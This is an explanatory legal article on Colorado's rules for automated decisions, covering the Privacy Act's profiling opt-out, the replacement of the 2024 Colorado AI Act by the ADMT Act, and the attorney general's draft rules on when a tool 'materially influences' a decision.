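# Colorado's law on automated decisions: profiling opt-outs, notice duties and the contrast with the EU AI Act

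## Which Colorado law this is and how it took its present form

Colorado regulates automated decisions about people through two statutes. The Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, dates from 2021 and has been in force since July 2023. Among other rights, it lets people opt out of certain kinds of profiling. The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (Senate Bill 26-189, or the ADMT Act) became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It gives people notice that an automated tool is in use, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a way to correct the data and an opportunity for human review, but no right to opt out.

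The label "Consumer Data Privacy in AI Act (2025)" does not appear to match any statute that Colorado has enacted. The two laws above each cover part of what it describes, but neither dates from 2025. The closest match from that year is a short act of August 2025 that postponed the 2024 Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205). The ADMT Act has since replaced the 2024 act, which never took effect.

### The basic terms

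The Privacy Act uses the term "profiling", which the law firm Orrick summarises as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict things like a person's economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements. A lender that uses bank records to estimate whether an applicant will repay is profiling the applicant. So is a shop that predicts what a customer will want next, though the prediction may have little effect on the customer. People can opt out only of profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether to grant a loan.

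The ADMT Act instead bases its scope on how a tool is used in decisions. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a prediction, ranking or score, which someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. A tool can therefore count as ADMT even if a person makes the final decision. The duties apply only to "covered ADMT", whose output materially influences a consequential decision. Materially influencing a decision means being a more than trivial factor in it and affecting its outcome.

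A consequential decision concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Decisions about price and other terms also count if they are likely to materially restrict that access.

When a landlord rejects an applicant based on a score from a tenant-screening company's software, the rejection is the consequential decision. The company that sells the software is the developer, and the landlord who uses it is the deployer. A firm also becomes a developer if it deliberately changes someone else's tool so much that the tool becomes covered ADMT. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates many of the same uses, calls the developer a "provider".

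Horizontal regulation applies one law to a technology across the whole economy, while sector-focused regulation sets separate rules for lending, insurance, hiring and so on. Colorado uses both. A section of its insurance code already prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through their use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. The ADMT Act is horizontal, with the same basic duties for landlords, employers and banks, but it accommodates sector law in places. Insurers subject to the insurance provision count as compliant with the ADMT Act in their insurance business. A lender's federal notice of a credit refusal can double as the state notice if it contains what the ADMT Act requires. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists such accommodations for health-care entities, insurers, creditors, schools and medical devices, and describes them as absent or underdeveloped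 in the 2024 Act.

### What the 2024 Act would have required

The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2024) described the 2024 Colorado AI Act as anti-discrimination legislation at its core. The act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) noted that the term "high-risk" resembled the language of the EU AI Act, while "consequential decision" resembled that of US state privacy laws.

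Its central duty was one of care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, that is, unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The remaining provisions gave that duty its content:

- A developer had to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and possible biases, publish information about its high-risk systems, and notify the attorney general on discovering that one of them had caused discrimination.
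- A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, carry out an impact assessment of each high-risk system every year, disclose publicly how it handled the risks, and likewise report any discrimination it discovered.

According to the abstract in Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers that met the specified provisions gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the firm had been careful unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A firm that had fallen short could still defend itself by proving that it had cured the violation and adopted a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, an analysis from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares this approach to a negligence standard, with a court asking whether the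 firm had behaved reasonably.

Deployers would have had to notify the person affected before the decision. If the decision went against that person, the deployer would have had to provide the principal reasons, an opportunity to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A separate, much broader section would have required firms to tell people when they were dealing with a consumer-facing AI system.

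The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required deployers to include in the advance notice, where applicable, the person's right to opt out of profiling in furtherance of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The provision cited the section of the Privacy Act that grants this right, and the 2024 Act created no opt-out of its own. The notice would have told people about the existing right at the moment when they might want to use it.

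That helps explain why people confuse the two laws, since anyone who reads only the notice provision could take the opt-out for part of the AI law. Both laws are also in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the Privacy Act as Part 13 and the AI law as Part 17, which adds to the confusion. Official documents also use different names for the 2024 law. The Colorado Attorney General's web page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* calls the 2024 bill the "ADMT Act". The statement of purpose in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) calls the 2024 law the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act" and gives its number as SB 24-204, which is one digit off.

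The ADMT Act does not require its notice to include that item. The opt-out itself remains, because Senate Bill 26-189 did not change the Privacy Act's own provisions. From January 2027, a person may therefore have a right to opt out of profiling even though the notice does not have to mention that right.

### From the 2024 Act to the ADMT Act

The 2024 bill passed the Senate on 3 May and the House on 8 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. In a letter to the legislature, quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Polis called Colorado "among the first in the country" to attempt to regulate the AI industry on such a scale. FPF reports that he had reservations about the effect on innovation and competition. The bill set a start date of 1 February 2026, and Byte Back observed at the time that the legislature would have another session in which to amend it before then. A companion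 bill, HB 24-1468, set up a work group to continue studying the text.

The spring 2025 session ended without amending the Act. According to the Wikipedia article *Colorado AI Act*, the main amending bill, SB 25-318, was abandoned for lack of consensus. Among other changes, it would have exempted some small and new developers from part of their disclosure duties. Several Democrats then tried to postpone the Act by amending a different bill, SB 25-322, but Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, filibustered the attempt.

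In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly about a budget shortfall, and put the AI law on its agenda. Titone, Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representative Jennifer Bacon introduced SB25B-004 as the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act", but the final version only changed the start date of the 2024 Act. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado's AI Act*, the legislature passed the bill on 26 August and Polis signed it two days later, moving the start to 30 June 2026.

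The pressure continued. FPF's account mentions complaints from industry groups that compliance would burden small businesses most, a turn against regulation in other states that left Colorado an outlier, and a constitutional challenge by Elon Musk's xAI. A coalition of labour, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups continued to defend the law. Polis convened a working group to find terms both sides could accept, and the governor's office drafted the new text.

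After two years of argument the bill itself moved very fast. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a bill tracker's page, has it introduced on 1 May 2026, through the Senate on 7 May, through the House on 9 May and signed on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 Act would have taken effect. (FPF dates the signing to 15 May, but the Department of Law's own statement has the 14th.)

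A Senate committee heard witnesses on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition, the state's technology association, its hospital association and its teachers' union in support. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports, a communications workers' local and the data industry's trade body asked for amendments. The working group's facilitator testified as neutral. The summary lists nobody as opposed outright, and the committee advanced the bill by five votes to none. Most of the bargaining had probably taken place in the working group, given that line-up and the eight days between introduction and final passage.

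### What the legislature dropped, kept and added

The table sets the main duties of the two acts side by side.

| Matter | 2024 Colorado AI Act | ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers | Dropped; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Internal governance | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments by deployers | Dropped |
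| Reports to the attorney general | On discovery of algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Public statements | Information on high-risk systems and the handling of their risks | Dropped |
| Consumer-facing AI in general | Disclosure that a person is dealing with AI | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Included possible biases and how to reduce them | Kept in narrower form: uses, training-data categories, known limitations, instructions |
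| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system, nature of the decision, Privacy Act opt-out | Kept in narrower form: that the deployer uses covered ADMT, and how to learn more |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, correction, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Kept in altered form: description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days, correction, human review so far as commercially reasonable |
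| Division of fault | No equivalent | Added: developers and deployers answer for discrimination according to relative fault |
| Indemnity clauses | No equivalent | Added: contracts cannot shift liability for a party's own discriminatory acts |

Most of the requirements that were dropped were preventive. Under the 2024 Act, a firm would have had to check its systems for discrimination whether or not anyone had complained. Under the ADMT Act, it must tell people that a tool is in use and respond to them if the outcome is bad, while the older statutes still govern discrimination. The new fault provisions settle how those statutes apply when one company built the tool and another used it. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for.

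FPF sees a drawback for business in this as well. Without prescribed controls, a firm has no checklist to point to when a court asks whether it behaved reasonably, and litigation may become harder to predict. The concern has some merit, but the old presumption protected firms only against claims by the attorney general under the 2024 Act itself. FPF notes that the Act never displaced liability under existing anti-discrimination statutes, so a rejected job applicant suing under one of them would not have faced the presumption, though the firm's impact assessments would probably have served as evidence. The ADMT Act states explicitly that compliance with it is no defence under any other law.

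The ADMT Act is stricter than the 2024 Act in at least one respect, because it does not have the earlier law's exemption of small deployers from some duties. In *A view from DC* (2026), Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that California's new rules on automated decisions bind only businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data, while Colorado's Act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. Both start on 1 January 2027.

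The ADMT Act also keeps some of the link to the Privacy Act, but in different provisions. It uses the Privacy Act's definitions of personal data and consumer, adding employees and job applicants to the definition of consumer. Its provision on correcting wrong data refers to the Privacy Act's list of rights.

### The attorney general's rules

The 2024 Act allowed the attorney general to make rules but did not require any. The ADMT Act requires the attorney general to make rules by 1 January 2027 on what deployers must disclose after an adverse outcome and on how correction and human review must work. The attorney general may also make rules on the rest of the Act, including on when an output materially influences a decision.

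Attorney General Phil Weiser's office took informal comments until 13 July 2026. In a letter of that date, FPF (2026) asked it to resolve tensions between the ADMT Act and the Privacy Act over the definition of automated decision-making, the transparency duties and the handling of people's requests. The office filed a first draft of the rules (4 CCR 904-6) on 11 August, together with rules for a separate statute on chatbots, and promised a revision by 23 September. The revised draft is dated 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). That left interested parties under three weeks before the public hearing, which the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had set for 26 October.

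Business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained that day about the short time allowed for implementation, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The Chamber wanted the duties under the rules to begin at least twelve months after final publication. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations pressed instead for stronger rules. The revised draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027.

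No announcement of final rules had appeared by early December 2026. On 26 October the Chamber still expected them only shortly before the start date. Zweifel-Keegan wrote on 20 November that California's regulations were finalised, but set out Colorado's duties from the statute.

The enacted text of the ADMT Act sets an effective date of 1 January 2027 and gives the attorney general a separate deadline for the rulemaking. It does not make the effective date conditional on the rules being finished, although the law firm Davis Polk describes it as conditional. If the rules are late, deployers would therefore still owe the notices, corrections and reviews from that day, even without rules to explain them.

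The clause on effective dates appears to contain a numbering error. It brought the two mandatory rulemaking powers into force on signature, along with subsection 6 of the enforcement section, which covers joining parties to a lawsuit. It presumably should have listed subsection 5, the general power to make rules, instead. Read literally, the clause delays the power to define material influence by rule until 1 January 2027, the day deployers need to know what the term means.

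## Which decisions and systems the Colorado law covers

The ADMT Act's duties begin only when a tool, a decision and the connection between them all meet the statute's definitions. The definitions refer to one another, so it is easiest to take them as four questions in order:

1. Does the tool process personal data and compute an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual?
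2. Is the tool outside the Act's list of excluded technologies?
3. Does the decision fall in one of the seven domains, and outside the Act's list of excluded decisions?
4. Does the output materially influence the decision?

If the answer to every question is yes, the tool is covered ADMT, and its deployer owes duties to the person concerned unless a special arrangement for that industry applies. The statute answers most of the first three questions, but the fourth depends heavily on the ADMT rules, which are not yet final.

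### The tool

The first question excludes very few tools, because even computed "other information" can count as an output and the definition does not require machine learning. A short program that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments meets the definition, just as a neural network does.

The exclusions do more of the work. In the enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly removed three groups of tools:

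- Fourteen named technologies, among them calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and spam filters. Spreadsheets are on the list only if they require human analysis and use no machine learning or language models.
- Tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.
- Chatbots and similar technology that meet two conditions. Nobody may have contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy must forbid using its content in them.

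Because of the word "solely", the same program can be outside the Act when it summarises an application letter and inside it when it grades the letter. The Act's definition of a consequential decision repeats the exclusion for summarising tools, but expressly requires that the system produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. In July 2026 the consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay asked the attorney general to clarify how this applies to general-purpose products. In their *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), they argued that the law should cover a firm that has ChatGPT generate a score for use in a decision, even though ChatGPT does not typically produce scores.

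In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the words "configured" and "intended by a person" could make the maker of a general chatbot lose the chatbot exclusion because of what its customers do. If an employer sets up the chatbot to grade applicants, in breach of the use policy, the chatbot no longer meets the first condition and the developer loses the exclusion. The Chamber wanted rules confirming that a general prohibition in the terms of service is enough, without active monitoring, and that a customer's intentions do not remove the developer's exclusion.

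The Act already gives developers some of this protection elsewhere, because they owe documentation only for uses for which the tool was marketed, configured, sold or licensed. For employers, the literal reading seems right, because otherwise they could escape the Act by breaking their supplier's rules.

### The decision

Several of the seven domains are narrower than their names suggest. Employment covers only people who are, or may become, employees, so a delivery platform that scores independent contractors appears to fall outside this domain. Housing means the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado. Insurance, however, extends from underwriting and pricing to claims handling.

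The statute does not define a "financial or lending service". In the August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the Colorado Department of Law proposes that the term cover credit and loans, sending or exchanging money, deposit and checking accounts, cheque cashing and instalment plans. Crenshaw objected that "instalment plans" could include a phone bought in instalments.

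The Act excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search, content moderation, cybersecurity, fraud prevention, and controls against money laundering outright. Software that chooses who sees a job advertisement is therefore outside the Act, although people who never see the advertisement are unlikely to apply. Other activities, including routine scheduling, classroom personalisation, customer service triage and student support, are excluded only as long as they do not materially influence a covered decision. For example, a program that assigns shifts is excluded until its output begins to affect something like how much someone earns.

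Both sides asked the attorney general to change which decisions the law covers. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay wanted "consequential decision" to include uses that could affect a person's safety or their emotional and reputational well-being. They proposed an open-ended list of examples, such as placement in gifted programmes, ranking staff for layoffs, eligibility for remote work and limits on how often a person receives medical care. The statute already covers some of these, such as layoff rankings, which plainly affect access to employment. A general test of well-being does not fit the statute and would probably require the legislature to amend it.

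The Chamber wanted the rules to exclude credit underwriting, risk-based pricing and compliance screening where these are already under federal supervision. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which makes lending a covered domain and includes a special provision on creditors' notices. The provision would have little purpose if underwriting fell outside the Act. The Chamber's other request, to exclude uniform decisions such as general product prices, fits the wording better, because a consequential decision has to be "about a consumer".

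### Material influence

The statute's term for a more than trivial factor is "non-de minimis factor". *De minimis* is the legal term for something too small to matter. An output can affect the outcome by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options, among other ways. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The definition does not specify how much weight is enough. It also does not distinguish a refusal that a machine issues alone from one that a person reaches with a machine's help. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, raised both points in July and asked for a test based on meaningful human involvement.

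In its August notice of hearing, the Colorado Department of Law put forward two possible standards and asked which it should adopt.

Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An output would not be de minimis just because other factors mattered more.

**Standard 2** would treat a factor as de minimis if it is not a substantial factor in the decision. An output could qualify if relevant factors independent of it played a "significantly larger role".

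Both standards contain the same presumption, which requires the deployer to produce evidence if it wants to show that the tool did not matter. It applies to an output that limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference. Three further things must be true:

- the output concerns the individual in question;
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or it screened the information that the decision-maker saw;
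- it is consistent with the eventual outcome.

The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect either standard to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

To rebut the presumption under Standard 1, a deployer must show that the decision was independent of the output. The decision-maker might have recorded a judgement before the output arrived, never looked at the output, decided against it, or applied another documented and consistent criterion, such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, the deployer must show that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information, that this information supported the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis.

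A loan officer might read a low score from a credit model, then find that the applicant's payslips and bank statements also point towards refusal, and refuse. Both standards presume that the score was material. Under Standard 1, the lender cannot rebut the presumption by showing that the payslips weighed more, and it has no earlier judgement to point to because the officer saw the score first. Under Standard 2, the lender probably can rebut the presumption. AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, supported Standard 2, arguing that Standard 1 would make nearly every model output in a credit process material, even where independent factors drove the decision.

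The same example shows a weakness in Standard 2. An officer who has just seen a low score may let it influence how they read ambiguous payslips, and none of the evidence required under Standard 2 would reveal this. Recording the officer's judgement before they see the score would reveal it, but the firm would then have to make its staff decide every case before consulting the tool. That removes much of the reason for buying a tool meant to save them the reading.

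The statutory text does not clearly favour either standard. Standard 1 is closer to the usual meaning of "de minimis", but the Act excludes trivial uses in a separate clause, so "non-de minimis" would add little if it meant only "more than trivial".

### What the October revision chose

The revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw's comments for the Chamber. It uses the "significantly larger role" test to define a de minimis factor. It keeps the presumption, which deployers can rebut with evidence of independent review of substantial information, consistently applied hard cut-offs, or other evidence from the time of the decision. In August, cut-offs had appeared only under Standard 1, so the revision combined the more lenient definition with grounds for rebuttal from both standards. The rules are not final, so Standard 2 is likely but not settled.

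The Chamber welcomed the choice but still considered the test too broad. It objected mainly to the third element of the presumption, that the output is consistent with the outcome, which Crenshaw said confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds still triggers the presumption, and this will happen more often the more accurate the tool is. The Chamber wanted to remove that element and use the current rebuttal factors as the test itself.

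The point about causation is correct, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. Standard 2 would excuse the reviewer in the Chamber's example if the firm kept a record of the review. The real burden is the cost of keeping those records, but the firm can do that much more easily than a rejected applicant can reconstruct what happened inside its offices.

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had also objected to the statutory threshold in July. It called "non-de minimis" significantly lower than the test in California, whose rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and warned of disruption to routine commercial and employment operations. Standard 2 partly meets this objection, since its criteria for human involvement are much the same as California's. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules do not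 cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

The consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay took the opposite view of the threshold. They supported the legislature's definition and argued that the Act should still cover a firm when a human acts as a final "rubber stamp". After the October revision, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

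Standard 2 gives the groups part of what they wanted on rubber-stamping, since a person who merely approves the tool's output has not analysed any other substantial information. It is less clear how much protection it offers when a hurried reviewer opens the file for a minute and then agrees with the score. That depends on what the attorney general and the courts accept as an independent review.

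The Chamber also asked for confirmation that tools which only apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an if-then eligibility check, are not covered ADMT, because they exercise no discretion. The statute contains no such exclusion, and a classification that follows from a fixed rule is still a computed output. The provision on cut-offs clearly helps a college that rejects everyone below a set grade average and also runs a predictive model. It may not help when the software's output is the cut-off, because the August wording referred to "other" criteria, meaning criteria besides the output.

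### The people and organisations

The Privacy Act's definition of a consumer covers Colorado residents acting in an individual or household context. The ADMT Act adds employees and job applicants who live in Colorado, as well as anyone whom a person doing business in Colorado evaluates for access to an opportunity there. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that this last group includes out-of-state applicants for jobs based in Colorado.

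The definition also appears to cover the reverse case. A Denver resident who applies for a job in Texas is a job applicant living in Colorado, and the employer comes under the Act if it does business in Colorado. The definition does not require an "employee" to live in Colorado. SIFMA asked the attorney general to limit the employment provisions to positions located in Colorado, which would remove both uncertainties but also exclude the Denver applicant.

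The Privacy Act's size thresholds do not apply here, so anyone doing business in Colorado can be a deployer, even a landlord renting out a single flat. A bank that builds a credit model and keeps it in-house is a deployer but not a developer.

The deployer is harder to identify when an outside company runs the tool and the client receives only a result. The August draft defined "deploy" as using covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. Under that definition, a landlord who buys scores from a screening company would seem to be deploying the company's tool. But the Colorado Department of Law still asked for comments on such arrangements, including one in which a staffing agency operates a tool, deals directly with the applicants and passes the output to an employer.

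Some organisations and products get special treatment, and the extent of it varies a good deal:

| Organisation or product | What the Act lifts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance-algorithm provision | The Act's duties in the practice of insurance | The Act's duties in decisions about jobs |
| Entities covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and contractors serving them | The definitions, documentation, notice, correction, review and enforcement sections | The same duties in decisions about jobs; a general notice to patients; disclosures when a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance |
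| Medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration | The same sections | The provisions on fault for discrimination |
| Schools subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records | Separate procedures for notice, correction and review | The substance of those duties, through the existing student-record procedures |
| Creditors that must send federal notices about credit decisions | A second, duplicate notice | The content that the Act requires, and the duties on correction and human review |

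The HIPAA exemption excludes much of health care from the Act. Most hospitals, doctors and health plans are HIPAA entities, so a tool that helps a Colorado hospital decide who gets a treatment is largely outside the Act. The exemption covers health-care providers only if they operate from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company in another state must meet the full duties. The exemption also does not apply to a clinic that is outside HIPAA because it never sends electronic claims.

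If a hospital uses covered ADMT to decide whether a patient qualifies for discounted care, it still has to describe the decision and the tool's role, list the types of information it relied on, and explain how to request a correction or a human review. It can do this in a general notice in advance or within thirty days of an adverse outcome.

Schools and creditors are not exempt. A school can use its ordinary procedures for inspecting and amending records if they give parents or students a reasonable way to ask for correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. A creditor that relies on its federal notice may add a short statement that says it used covered ADMT and explains how to learn more. Crenshaw asked for compliance with the federal notice laws to be enough by itself, but the statute requires the notice to meet the Act's standards too, and a rule probably could not change that.

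### Four borderline tools

A résumé ranker is covered under either standard. For example, an employer receives 300 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter opens only the top twenty. The tool processes personal data, the decision concerns employment, and the ranking has screened what the recruiter sees. The presumption applies, and the employer has almost nothing to rebut it with, because nobody looked at any other information about the remaining 280 applicants.

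If the recruiter reads all 300 applications and treats the ranking as one consideration, coverage depends on which standard applies. The ranking would probably still be covered under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, it may not be covered if the recruiter's own reading played a significantly larger role. A ranking given equal weight would still be covered, and so would the August draft's example of a hiring score that counts as much as the interviewers' scores.

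**A chatbot that drafts interview notes** is probably outside the Act, as a summarising tool, if it only turns a recording into notes for a manager to read. The exclusion is slightly unclear because it refers to "human review of administrative processing", where the drafters presumably meant "or" instead of the first "of". The parallel exclusion in the definition of a consequential decision does not contain that phrase, and it covers tools that summarise information for human review.

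Notes that include "communication: 8/10" are different, because the tool has produced a score. Whether a remark such as "seemed evasive" is covered depends more on the rules. The August notice defined "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion, which would include it. A summary can also sway a manager by what it leaves out, but the Act does not cover that as long as the tool makes no inference of its own.

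**A fraud filter.** A bank's software flags an account application as likely identity theft, and the bank refuses to open the account. The filter's classification of the applicant decides the outcome in a covered domain, but the Act excludes activities relating to technology used for fraud prevention, including identity verification. An honest applicant flagged by mistake therefore gets no explanation or review under the ADMT Act. This follows from the statute, whichever of the two standards applies. The exclusion probably doesn't cover other uses of the same score, such as setting a credit limit.

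**A tenant score that the landlord may ignore.** The landlord's freedom to disregard the score does not take it outside the Act, since an output that merely assists a decision can count. What matters is what the landlord does with it:

- If the landlord never opens the report, and the score has not screened the applications, it plays no part in the decision.
- If the landlord reads a low score and lets the flat on the usual terms anyway, the output does not match the outcome and the presumption does not arise.
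- If the landlord accepts the tenant but asks for a larger deposit because of the score, the tool is likely to be covered. One of the August draft's examples involves a deposit score that an employee reviews.
- If the landlord reads a low score and refuses, the presumption applies and the answer depends on the rules. Under Standard 1, the landlord would need something like a decision noted down before the report arrived. Under Standard 2, it could be enough to show that the landlord checked the applicant's income and references and that these also supported a refusal.

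The landlord must give notice before using a covered tool, but the presumption depends on whether the score matches an outcome that is not yet known. A landlord who buys scores and might rely on them would be safer giving notice to every applicant.

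## How a person opts out of profiling in Colorado

The right to opt out of profiling comes from the *Colorado Privacy Act* (2021), at section 6-1-1306(1)(a)(I)(C) of the Colorado Revised Statutes, not from the ADMT Act. It lets people refuse profiling that a company carries out "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects" on them. The same subsection lets them opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data.

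The Act's opt-out covers only decisions that result in the provision or denial of lending and other financial services, insurance, housing, education, job opportunities, health care, criminal justice, or access to essential goods or services. This list overlaps heavily with the ADMT Act's seven domains but adds criminal justice and privately supplied essentials. It is also narrower because it mentions only provision and denial, so a score that merely raises a tenant's deposit may fall outside the opt-out, even though the ADMT Act can cover it. A person can opt out without waiting for a bad result.

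The Privacy Act covers a company that does business in Colorado, or deliberately aims commercial products or services at Coloradans, and meets one of two size tests. A company meets them if it either handles the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers in a calendar year, roughly one Coloradan in sixty, or handles the data of at least 25,000 and makes money (or gets a discount) from selling personal data. Since July 2025, smaller companies that hold biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints or facial maps, have also had to comply, but only for those identifiers. A landlord with a single flat can be a deployer under the ADMT Act but is far too small for the opt-out to apply.

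### Three levels of human involvement

The statute grants the right without regard to how much a person takes part in the decision. The distinction comes from the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (4 CCR 904-3), which sort automated processing into three levels:

- Solely automated processing has no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention.
- Human-reviewed processing has a person who looks at it but gives it no meaningful consideration, or who cannot affect the result.
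- Human-involved processing has a person who meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome.

Part 9 of the rules, on profiling, requires companies to honour an opt-out if the profiling is solely automated or human-reviewed. They may refuse if it is human-involved.

Suppose a large property company scores rental applicants with its own software, using their payment history in its other buildings. If the software rejects low scorers by itself, the processing is solely automated. If a leasing agent clicks "confirm" on every rejection, the processing is human-reviewed. The company must honour an opt-out in both cases. If the agent considers each score and is free to accept the applicant anyway, the processing is human-involved, and the company can refuse the opt-out.

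A company that refuses for this reason must give the applicant an explanation that identifies the decision and the categories of data, and describes in plain language the logic of the profiling and the human's role. The explanation must also cover how the company uses the profile in the decision, what benefits and consequences may follow, and how the applicant can correct or delete the data. A link to the privacy notice is enough if the notice contains all of this. The company does not have to disclose trade secrets.

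The test for human involvement is not very demanding. Meaningful consideration of "any output" is enough, so an agent who reflects on the score and looks at nothing else seems to qualify. The ADMT Act sets a higher standard for the human review it offers after an adverse outcome, requiring the reviewer to have training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. A company can therefore refuse an opt-out because of human involvement that would not count as a review under the ADMT Act.

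How the leasing agent reviews the application also determines which of the two laws helps the applicant. If the agent considers only the score, the company can refuse the opt-out, but the applicant can ask for a human review after a rejection because the score materially influences the decision. If the agent also checks income and references thoroughly, the company can still refuse the opt-out, and the applicant may have no right to a review either under the standard in the October draft of the ADMT rules. If the software rejects the applicant by itself, the applicant can use both laws, provided that the company is large enough for the Privacy Act to apply.

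While the attorney general was preparing the Privacy Act rules, the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) argued that the opt-out should apply to a broad range of profiling decisions. CCIA's *CPA Comments on Final Draft Rules* (2023) objected to the definition of human-involved processing and warned of operational challenges. The resulting opt-out is narrower than the statute's wording, but it covers more than purely automated decisions, though Orrick's tracker of state AI laws describes it as limited to those. That limit appears in Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In Colorado, a company cannot defeat the opt-out by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces.

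It is debatable whether rules can narrow a right so much when the statute grants it without any such exception. No Colorado court appears to have considered the question.

Part 9 dates from 2023, and the attorney general's office has since amended the Privacy Act rules, so a company should draft its notices from the current text. The office announced its latest revisions on 9 October 2025, according to *Colorado Attorney General’s Office Finalizes Latest Colorado Privacy Act Rulemaking* (Stauss and Dolen, 2025).

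### Making the request

The company has to describe the profiling first. Its privacy notice must state:

- which decisions involve profiling, and what categories of data go into it;
- the logic of the profiling and its place in the decision, including any human role;
- whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and with what outcome;
- the benefits and possible consequences of the decision;
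- how to opt out.

From January 2027, a company covered by both laws will also have to give the ADMT Act's shorter advance notice, and many applicants will probably read only that one. FPF points out that the ADMT Act requires deployers to tell people about their existing Privacy Act rights only after an adverse decision. By then it is too late to opt out of the profiling that led to the decision.

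In addition to a privacy notice, the company must offer a clear and conspicuous way to opt out at or before the time of the profiling. If it uses a link, the link must lead straight to the opt-out and have a plain label, such as "Your Privacy Choices". The process should take as few steps as possible. The company cannot make anyone open a new account, though it can ask people to use one they already have. If someone submits a request the wrong way, the company must either treat it as valid or explain how to submit it properly.

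The company must use a commercially reasonable method to confirm the identity of the person making the request. Whether a method is reasonable depends on the sensitivity of the data, the harm an impostor could do and the cost of checking. The company should rely on data it already has where possible. It may use any extra data only for the check and must delete it soon afterwards. It cannot charge a fee, and if it wants a notarised statement, it must pay the notary. If it cannot confirm the person's identity with reasonable effort, it may decline the request, but it must tell the person so and explain how to fix the problem.

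The company must stop the profiling as soon as feasible and without undue delay, taking into account its size and complexity, and must instruct its suppliers to stop too. It has 45 days from receiving the request to tell the person what it has done. It can take another 45 days where reasonably necessary, if it explains why within the first 45.

**Refusal and appeal.** A company that refuses a request must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. The appeal goes to the company itself, which has 45 days to answer in writing and may be able to extend that by 60 days. It must also tell the person that they can contact the attorney general if they are unhappy with the result.

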